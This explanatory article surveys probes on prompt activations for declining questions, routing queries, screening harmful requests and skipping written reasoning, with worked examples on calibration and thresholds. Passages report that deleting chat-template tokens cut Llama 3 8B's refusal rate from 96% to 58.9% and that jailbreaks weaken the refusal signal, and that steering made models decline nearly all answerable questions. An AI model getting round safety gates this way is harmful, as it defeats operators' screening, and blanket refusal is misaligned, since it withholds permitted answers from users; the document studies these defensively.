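# Using probes on the prompt to decline questions, route queries and screen harmful requests before a language model answers

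## How a reading of the prompt becomes a decision

A pre-generation probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state after the model has processed a prompt but before it has written any of the answer. The probe can estimate, for example, the chance that the answer will be wrong, that a cheaper model would do as well, or that the request is harmful. The system can then act on the estimate before generating an answer. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a diagnostic tool for finding out what the layers of a neural network encode, and using probes to make decisions in a running system is a newer development.

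### From the prompt to the first token

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector by adding information from other tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and the output of a small neural network that works on that token alone. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector. Counting the starting vector, the model produces 29 × 2,048, or about 59,000, numbers for each token.

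Attention in these models runs in one direction, so a token's activation can depend on that token and the ones before it, but not on the ones after it. In the question "Which river runs through Vienna?" the activation at "river" contains no information about the word "Vienna", while the activation at the question mark can reflect the whole sentence.

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in serving a request. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each back in as input for the next, until it produces an end marker. Prefill also caches intermediate results for every prompt token, and decoding reads from this cache and adds to it (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).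 Each token of the answer takes one pass through the model, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes in sequence. A probe that runs at the end of prefill adds almost no arithmetic, and if it stops the request there, the model skips decoding.

Probes usually read the prompt-final position, the last token or tokens before the answer begins. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so the last position is the one with access to the whole prompt. The answer also starts there. At the top layer, one linear step turns this position's activation into a score for each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-1.7B's vocabulary, and those scores determine the first word of the answer. Kazei also argues against reading any later, because once the model has written a few words, its activations mix what the prompt evoked with what the model has already committed to, and a probe can no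 longer separate the two.

The last token of a prompt usually comes from the chat template rather than the user. A chat model only continues a sequence, so software wraps the conversation in this template, a fixed pattern of control tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes a setting that appends the tokens for the start of the assistant's turn. Without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying, though some models have no such opening marker. In the Qwen2.5 format, the user's last word is followed by a marker that closes the turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. DeepSeek-R1's template also opens the model's written reasoning.

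These positions all come after the whole request, but they carry different information. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's text with the last token of the template in three chat models. At each position, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of each harmful request that the model accepted and each harmless request that it refused. At the end of the user's text, these exceptions were mostly closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness, while at the end of the template they were closer to the average for requests that got the same response, refusal or acceptance. Deleting the template tokens after the instruction also made refusals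 less common. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%.

A safety gate that uses a probe on the last token may be detecting the model's coming refusal more than the harm in the request. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place.

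For other purposes, the best position has to be found by experiment. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict success on mathematics and coding problems, trying every layer and every template position and keeping the best combination. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B read layer 21 four tokens before the end. The best probe for gpt-oss-20b read the final token, at layer 15 or 17 depending on the reasoning effort.

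### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant, or bias. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this form to test whether activations separate right from wrong options in multiple-choice questions; Lugoloobi and colleagues omit the bias. For a toy activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the products sum to 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding the bias gives 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65. If the probe predicts correctness, this is an estimated 65% chance that the model will answer the prompt correctly.

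The weights come from examples of what the model later did. For MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran each model on 6,000 training problems and saved the activations from the prompt. They sampled five answers to each problem and labelled it 1 if the most frequent answer was right and 0 if not. Fitting leaves the language model unchanged and chooses the weights w that minimise the penalty over all examples, plus an extra term that penalises large weights. The penalty is −log p for a problem labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a problem labelled 0. At p = 0.65, it is 0.43 if the model was right and 1.05 if it was wrong.

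Each label applies only to one model and one way of sampling answers, so a different model needs its own probe. A probe also often has more weights than there are training examples. Kazei had 784 questions and 2,048 numbers per activation, so a probe could memorise its training set. Kazei therefore compressed each activation to 16 numbers before fitting the probe.

Safety gates use the same method, but their labels describe the request rather than the model's later behaviour. For the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless questions that resemble them.

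### Reading one position, all of them, or the answer too

A pooled probe combines the activations of all the prompt's tokens, not just those at the end. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes the common methods: average the per-token scores, take the highest score, take the highest average over a short sliding window, or learn a second set of weights ("attention") that determines how much each token counts.

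Averaging the token scores and taking their maximum can lead to different decisions. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten belong to a harmful request and score +5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94 because the harmless tokens outweigh the request, while the maximum is +5 and catches it. But the maximum would also flag an innocent document if a single stray token scored +5.

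The evidence does not favour one method in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scored company-related text on environmental, social and governance themes, got its best result from the last token on the first theme and from max pooling on the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC (a measure explained below). Those comparisons put max pooling at a disadvantage, because the weights were learned from last tokens only and then applied to every token. A probe that learns its weights across the whole prompt can do better. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), attention pooling over the prompt clearly beat a linear probe. With graded labels instead of yes-or-no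 labels, it performed about as well as a probe that read the finished answer.

Streaming probes keep scoring the exchange while the model generates its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that produces a new score at each token, smoothing over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. It can catch harm that appears only in the answer and stop the answer partway, but by then the system has already used compute on the tokens generated so far. Only last-position and pooled probes can act before generation.

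### How good is a score?

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model will answer each of five questions correctly. It gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three questions the model then answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two it gets wrong. Matching each correctly answered question with each incorrectly answered one makes six pairs. The correctly answered question has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

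A probe's AUROC means little without a baseline, since a classifier that sees only the question's text may do nearly as well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for a last-position probe on 444 programming tasks, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. Length is a weak baseline, and Kazei used stronger ones, including word counts, topic and expected difficulty. On ConfabQA, Kazei's own set of 784 factual questions, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat these baselines by about 3 percentage points of accuracy or less, which is within the noise. On two standard trivia sets, the gain for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points. How much the activations add evidently varies widely from model to model.

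AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores above would change the probabilities but leave AUROC at 0.83. The probabilities can be taken at face value only if the probe is calibrated. Of 100 questions that a calibrated probe scores at 0.8, the model answers about 80 correctly. If the model answers only 60 correctly, the probe is overconfident. A common fix is Platt scaling, which Lugoloobi and colleagues apply. It takes the raw score z from before the sigmoid and fits two numbers, a and c, on held-out data so that sigmoid(a·z + c) matches the observed frequencies. For example, a raw score of 1.4 originally gives a probability of 0.80, but with a = 0.5 and c = −0.3 it gives sigmoid(0.4), or 0.60. As long as a is positive, scaling preserves the order of the questions and therefore the AUROC.

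Once a system sets a threshold and acts on one side of it, there are two error rates to watch. If a safety gate flags 20 of 1,000 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 2%. If it lets through 5 of 50 harmful ones, its false negative rate is 10%. A lower threshold flags more of both kinds, which brings the second rate down and pushes the first up. (How many of the flagged requests are really harmful depends also on how common harmful requests are.)

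### From score to action

The same kind of score can trigger different actions, one of which is declining to answer. If the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, the system says that it does not know or hands the question to a person. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that models' own "I don't know" answers correlated strongly with the score of a correctness probe applied only to the question.

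A probe's estimate can also be used to choose which model answers. In the simplest version, Lugoloobi and colleagues send a problem to the stronger model whenever the probe's estimate for the weaker one falls below a threshold. With several candidates, they pick the model with the highest p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight the operator puts on cost. Suppose a small model has p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, and a large one has p = 0.9 and c = 1. The rule picks the large model when λ = 0.1 (0.80 to 0.69) and the small one when λ = 0.5 (0.65 to 0.40). The candidates can also be the same model with different reasoning budgets, which limit how much reasoning it writes before answering. This rule depends more on calibration than a single threshold does, because it compares probabilities from different probes.

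A safety gate blocks a request or escalates it. Kramár and colleagues describe a system with a single threshold, above which it intervenes, and a cascade with two. In the cascade, requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a more expensive language model checks those in between.

Each of these rules needs a threshold, and the right one depends on the penalty for each kind of error, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose declining a question carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong answer a penalty of C. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, answering has an expected penalty of (1 − p)·C, so declining is better whenever p is below 1 − 1/C. This threshold is 0.8 for C = 5 and one third for C = 1.5. On the five questions above, the strict threshold declines four, for a total penalty of 4. The lenient one declines one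 and lets one wrong answer through, for a total of 1 + C. With the same probe, and therefore the same AUROC, the strict threshold is better when C = 5 (4 against 6) and the lenient one is better when C = 1.5 (2.5 against 4).

Operators often choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on held-out data. Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks. A false alarm on an everyday coding request therefore counts ten times as much as a missed attack. An operator more worried about missed attacks would run the same probe at a lower threshold.

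## Declining questions the model is likely to get wrong

A system that declines questions needs an estimate of how likely the model is to answer each one correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attached an extra output to language models and trained them to produce this estimate from the question alone. They called it P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and added a copy of the question to the training set for each answer, labelled "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. They also trained models to state their confidence as a percentage, hoping this would carry over better to new kinds of question, but they did not find the large benefit they had hoped for.

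Those models were proprietary, and Kadavath and colleagues released no code. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment on open models in 2025.

### Predicting a right answer from the question

The researchers used six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and questions from six datasets. TriviaQA supplied 60,000 general trivia questions. They built three narrower sets from public tables: Cities (which country is this city in?), Notable People (what year was this person born?) and Medals (which country won gold in this Olympic event?). The last two sets were simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems that take several steps. All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses were unlikely.

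For each question, they saved the activation at the question's final token, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe is even simpler than the linear probe with fitted weights. They averaged the activations of the questions that the model got right (μ_true) and those of the questions it got wrong (μ_false), and took the difference between the averages as the "correctness direction":

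w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / |w|

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and |w| is the length of w. For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1). A new question with activation (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the "right" side. Its second number doesn't affect the score because both averages have the same second number.

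The researchers set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model. The best layer ranged from around the middle of the network (layer 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B) to near its end (layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). A direction learned from 2,560 trivia questions did as well as one learned from about 48,500, and 160 questions were enough for a fairly stable result.

The table gives the AUROC of a direction learned only from TriviaQA.

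| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Notable People | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
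| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

A direction learned from trivia carries over well to cities and birth years, less well to Olympic medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with two alternatives that ignore activations. One was to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The other was a classifier trained on the question's text, as summarised in a vector by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA itself the text classifier won: its stronger version scored between 0.834 and 0.898, and beat the direction for all six models. Away from TriviaQA the order reversed. Leaving GSM8K aside, the direction came out ahead of both alternatives in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. (The exceptions were Qwen on Medals, where the text classifier did better, and Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where the stated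 confidence did.)

The text classifier may learn which trivia topics a model is bad at, which doesn't help once the topics change. The case for using activations is therefore weaker than the transfer results suggest for an operator whose traffic looks much like its labelled examples, and stronger for one whose questions keep changing.

The failure on GSM8K is harder to interpret. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems, so there were plenty of successes and failures to tell apart, and adding more trivia questions to the training data did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on different internal signals. But the same direction scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, so arithmetic alone can't explain the failure. Unlike those sums, the word problems need several steps that build on each other. A probe trained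 on GSM8K itself reached 65% to 67% accuracy, against about 50% for the one trained on trivia, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who train directly on mathematics problems, get a useful signal, though it weakens when the model reasons at length.

### Refusals the model would have made anyway

Some of the models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, even though the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong answers. The questions that got these replies scored lower on the correctness direction than the questions the models answered incorrectly, so the direction seems to track something like confidence. For example, Mistral 7B gave no birth year for Victoria, a member of the German royal family, and that question had a very low score. The same model gave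 A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years late, and that question was among its highest-scoring mistakes, so an abstention system based on this score would let the model answer it.

These refusals also make the AUROC figures harder to interpret. A probe's AUROC improves when it gives a low score to a question that the model then declines by itself, but this saves an abstention system little more than a few tokens. The system is useful mainly for catching wrong answers that the model would otherwise have given.

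Kazei found that a probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 83% of its advantage over classifiers that use only the question when he left refusals out of the evaluation. It kept about 81% when he transferred it between his own ConfabQA questions and two trivia sets without refitting it. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of their advantage in this transfer. So the good transfer that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for factual questions may not hold for other models, at least small ones.

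Kazei's data also show why a model's own refusals are a poor substitute for a probe. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of the 784 ConfabQA questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. Its refusals apparently depended more on a recent date in the question than on whether it had learned the answer.

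### Where to set the threshold

The threshold rule for penalties carries over to the case where right answers earn something. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 3 and declining is worth 0. With a probability p of being right, the average value of answering is

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−3) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p exceeds 0.75, so the system should decline any question with a lower p. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may reject a case but incur a penalty for doing so.

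Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a general form that allows declining to have different values depending on whether the model would have been right. Write A for the value of answering and D for the value of declining. The system should answer when

p > (D_wrong − A_wrong) / [(A_right − D_right) + (D_wrong − A_wrong)]

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (0 + 3) / [(1 − 0) + (0 + 3)], or 0.75 again. Suppose declining a question the model would have got right has a payoff of −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the user gives up on the product. The threshold then falls to 3/4.5, or about 0.67, and the system answers more often.

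Declining questions can lower a system's error rate, but it also reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A probe flags 200 questions to decline, 120 of which the model would have gotten wrong. The system now answers 800 questions and gets 180 wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 22.5%, but it also withholds 80 correct answers. Declining 200 questions at random would have removed about 60 errors and left the error rate at about 30%. A perfect probe would have removed 200 errors and lowered the rate to 12.5%.

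Declining questions is worthwhile only if errors are penalized heavily enough. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, declining raises the total score from −200 (700 for right answers minus 900 for errors) to +80 (620 minus 540). If an error loses only 0.5 points, declining lowers the total from 550 to 530, and the system should have answered everything. The break-even penalty in this example is two thirds of a point.

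The rule works only with a calibrated probe. At a score of 0.8, the expected gain is 0.2 per answer, but if the model is right only 60% of the time at that score, each answer loses 0.6 on average. Subramani and colleagues point out that calibration alone isn't enough. In the example above, a probe that gave every question a score of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, since the model is right 70% of the time, but with a threshold of 0.75 it would decline all 1,000 questions.

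The correctness direction gives a score rather than a probability, so it must be calibrated before this rule applies. A threshold chosen on one kind of question can also fail badly on another, even when the AUROC is high, so an operator can't rely on AUROC alone. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned their TriviaQA directions into yes-or-no classifiers, the one for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840 on Cities but an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. It still ranked the questions fairly well, but the cut-off chosen on TriviaQA no longer separated those the model would get right from those it would get wrong. The classifier for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.835 on simple sums and an accuracy of 52%.

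### Testing the whole policy

A fairer test is to let the system decline questions at a set threshold and measure its error rate on the ones it still answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing methods at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. A system that answers half its questions with 15% errors isn't necessarily better than one that answers four fifths with 20% errors, because the second might do as well if it also declined half. Varying the threshold produces a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate at each level of coverage.

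Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested abstention in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They trained a correctness probe on prompt activations for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and used general trivia and two sets of biomedical and medical questions. For target error rates between 5% and 30%, they chose the most lenient threshold that met the target on held-out questions, then measured how close the error rate on new questions came to the target. Conformal methods add a statistical guarantee to the choice of threshold.

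The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and treats wide disagreement as a warning. On TriviaQA, the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), while semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813). Semantic entropy misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the samples don't disagree. The probe still gave many of those answers a high risk score.

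Combining an entropy method with the correctness probe generally worked best. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods alone could reach a 15% error rate only by declining nearly every question, and their error rates on new questions were well above the strict targets. Adding the correctness probe reduced both problems, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the medical set, the hardest of the three. Computing semantic entropy by sampling answers also defeats the purpose of deciding before generation. Phillips and colleagues therefore tested a version that needs less compute, in which a second probe estimates semantic entropy from the prompt, so the system can make the whole decision at the end of prefill.

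This tests an abstention policy and is a much better guide to deployment than AUROC, but it is still an offline test on short benchmark questions. Neither Phillips and colleagues nor Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a probe with real users, so their results don't show what people do after the system declines. For example, users who reword a declined question until the system answers it would undo some of the reduction in errors.

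### Questions that the supplied passage cannot answer

Many systems give the model a document along with the question, and the document may not contain the answer. Predicting whether it does is a different problem from predicting whether the model will answer correctly, because the label depends on the question and the document. Researchers can assign this label without running the model.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied how to detect unanswerable questions with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They drew 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable, from each of four datasets of questions paired with passages. They computed the difference between the average activations of unanswerable and answerable examples at every layer and at each template token after the prompt, and each difference gave a candidate direction.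 They then added each direction to the model's activations and chose as the probe the one that most increased the model's likelihood of beginning its reply with "unanswerable".

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe caught on average 83.6% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. The models were much less reliable at declining these questions on their own. On RepLiQA, a set built from documents that are not on the web, the probe caught 96.1% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama declined only 15.4% without special instructions and 41.9% when instructed to abstain where necessary.

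That is the most favourable case, though. Lavi and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, averaged here over answerable and unanswerable questions. The probe scored higher than the abstention instruction on all four datasets for Llama. For Gemma, it scored clearly higher on two, about the same on a third and lower on MuSiQue (75.9 against 79.2), whose questions require facts from several passages. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so an operator should try one before building a probe.

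The threshold problem appears here too. A direction learned from MuSiQue on Llama detected only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, a set based on Wikipedia articles. When Lavi and colleagues kept the direction but reset the threshold with labelled SQuAD examples, it detected 78.1%. Across all the datasets, resetting the threshold brought directions learned on other datasets to within 2.6% of those learned on the target dataset. The directions also transferred better than a logistic regression classifier trained on the activations, whose detection rate fell by 30.2% on unfamiliar datasets, against 7.4% for the directions. But Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold only for the directions, and resetting it might have helped the classifier too.

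Some of the remaining errors come from the data. Lavi and colleagues read 100 of the probe's mistakes and attributed 53 to the probe itself. In 26 cases the dataset's label was wrong, and most of the others involved an awkwardly worded question or a passage that did not clearly link the question to its answer.

The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions is a more serious problem for deployment. On SQuAD, the probe for Llama caught 80.3% of the unanswerable questions, but judging by its F1, it also flagged about 15% of the answerable ones. If only 100 of 1,000 real questions were unanswerable, the probe would flag about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 135 of the other 900, so most of the questions it declined would have had an answer in the passage.

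The directions also work to some extent without a passage. With a new threshold, they reached an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, which includes questions that are subjective or have no scientific consensus. Their F1 was lower, 59 to 62, on questions that contain a false assumption.

### Detecting impossible questions without examples of failure

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tried to avoid the need for unanswerable training examples. The method averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens and measures how far the result lies from the average for a set of answerable prompts. A large distance suggests something is wrong with the question. Du tested this on matched pairs that differ in one element, such as "What is the next prime number after 29?" and the same question about "the largest prime number".

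On 50 pairs of mathematical questions, the AUROC was 0.78 to 0.84 for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On pairs of factual questions, such as one about the capital of France and one about the capital of France in 2050, it was 0.66 to 0.71, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant for any model. Du's explanation is that an undefined quantity disrupts the normal form of a mathematical question, whereas a question about the future looks like any other factual question.

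The mathematical result is reasonably solid for what it covers, although Du concedes that the impossible questions may simply be worded unusually. The factual result rests on only ten pairs. Du argues that ten were enough because an earlier run with ten mathematical pairs had found a significant effect, but that holds only if a factual effect would be equally large. The test could easily have missed a weaker signal, or one that a trained probe would find. The result isn't yet a reason to expect probes to fail on factual questions, but operators can't use Du's method on them.

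Du also tested 20 impossible mathematical questions, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each made up answers to ten of them. On two of the questions with the largest distances, Qwen correctly refused while Llama made up an answer, so a clear signal in the activations did not always lead to a refusal.

A small experiment posted on a web forum found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with 97.4% accuracy, weighting the two classes equally, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It also declined about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a question had an answer. The experiment covered only one model, and a small language model judged the replies, with only 15 of its judgments checked by hand. The 97.4% may also overstate how well the probe detects answerability, because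 the answerable questions came from other benchmarks and the probe could partly be detecting their style.

One response to this gap is to change the activations so that the model refuses. When Lavi and colleagues added a strong push along their direction, the models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of the answerable ones. For selective declining, it makes more sense to leave the activations alone and apply a separate rule to the probe's score.

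### Searching instead of declining

A low score can also trigger a document search, so the user may still get an answer. *Probing-RAG* (2024) trains a probe to do this. The model attempts each training question with and without retrieved documents, and the probe learns to trigger a search when the attempt is wrong. But the probe reads activations recorded while the model writes its reasoning and answer, so the system must generate a draft before deciding whether to search. Any gain is therefore not evidence that a probe reading only the prompt would help.

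The payoff rule shows when such a trigger would be worthwhile. Suppose a right answer is still worth 1 and a wrong one −3, and each search subtracts 0.1. If the model is right 85% of the time after searching, a search is worth 4 × 0.85 − 3 − 0.1, or 0.3. That is better than declining, which is worth 0, and better than answering directly whenever p is below 0.825. If the model is right only 70% of the time after searching, a search is worth −0.3 and declining is better. Searching is better than declining only when the model is then right more than 77.5% of the time. The questions that matter here are those the model already found hard, and a search may help less with them than average.

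An unanswerability probe could help here by checking whether the retrieved passage contains the answer before the model starts writing. Lavi and colleagues came close to testing this with two of the datasets they used, in which the unanswerable examples pair a question with a paragraph that resembles the correct one but lacks the answer, much as a poor search result would. With a direction learned on the same dataset, the probe caught 72% to 83% of these cases.

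## Skipping the written reasoning when the outcome is already predictable

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, a practice called chain of thought, and the reasoning usually takes far more tokens than the answer. If a probe can predict from the prompt which answer the reasoning will lead to, the system can skip the reasoning and return that answer immediately. This saves most of the computation that declining the question would save, but the user still gets an answer.

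Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested this on text classification, where the answer is one of a few fixed labels. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, Llama 3.1 8B wrote two sentences about bone cells and then chose "resorb". For many such questions, they saved the activation of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of 32 and let the model write its explanation and answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the saved activation. The training label is the model's own answer, right or wrong, so nobody has to grade the answers.

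On eight multiple-choice datasets, the probe predicted the model's eventual answer better than chance. It was right 88% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, but much less often on medical entrance exams. Returning every prediction would make answers much less accurate on the harder datasets, so the system returns a prediction only when the probe is confident and otherwise lets the model reason as usual.

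### What conformal calibration guarantees

Ashok and May take their approach to the threshold from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's unreliable confidence into a statistical guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the probe did not see in training (they suggest about 500).
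2. Give each example a score that is high when the probe was badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. Here the "true" label is the answer the model eventually chose.
3. Pick a tolerated error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new query, keep every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

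Suppose nine held-out questions have two possible answers each. The probe's probabilities for its preferred answers are 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60, and the model eventually agrees with all of them except the one at 0.80. Each question's score is one minus the probability the probe gave the model's actual answer. The eight matches therefore have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, and the mismatch has a score of 0.80. For α = 0.1, the cut-off is the ninth smallest score (10 × 0.9 = 9), which is 0.80, so the procedure keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.20. If a new question has probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, the procedure keeps one label, which the system can return. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, it keeps both, so the model has to reason.

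If the new question comes from the same source as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In nine of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the kept labels include the model's eventual answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the probe is, but a bad probe will often keep both labels, and then the written reasoning can't be skipped.

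The 90% guarantee also counts questions where the system keeps both labels, so its single-label answers can be correct less than 90% of the time. Suppose it keeps both labels for 500 of 1,000 new questions. Both labels together always include the correct one, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the other 500 questions. Only 80% of the single-label answers would then be correct.

Ashok and May describe the standard rule and its guarantee, but they set the threshold in their experiments by a different rule. They choose the lowest probability threshold above which at least 90% of held-out predictions match the model's eventual answer. In the example, a threshold of 0.60 is too low because only eight of the nine predictions above it match, or 89%. The lowest threshold that works is 0.85, where all five match.

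The standard guarantee can't be behind Ashok and May's results. They describe a procedure that keeps either one label or none, and keeping none always counts as a miss. As *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) points out, the guarantee then limits the combined rate of errors and deferrals, here to 10% of queries. But on the multiple-choice sets, Ashok and May's system deferred to the model on 63% of questions on average.

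A later result covers what is in effect their rule. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that

P(match, given that the system returns the prediction) ≥ 1 − α − 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves along the sorted examples when one example is left out, so it measures how unstable the threshold is. E[K] is its average. With α = 0.1 and E[K] = 5, the guaranteed match rate is 89.1% for 1,000 calibration examples and 81.1% for 100. In the nine-question example, leaving out the single mismatch lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.60, so the bound is nearly useless with so few examples. Angelopoulos expects K to be small in practice if the scores rank the cases reasonably well.

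Both guarantees require the calibration examples and the new query to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, but this no longer holds if the traffic changes. The guarantees are also averages over all such queries, so the match rate can be far below 90% on one topic if it is higher on others. They cover only agreement with the model's own reasoned answer, so if that answer is wrong 30% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated system will reproduce most of the errors.

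### Savings on classification tasks

Ashok and May tested the system on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. They count 27 datasets, although their lists name 26. With the match target at 90%, the system cut the number of passes through the model by 65% on average and by at least 4.7% on every dataset. Compared with full reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 1.34 points.

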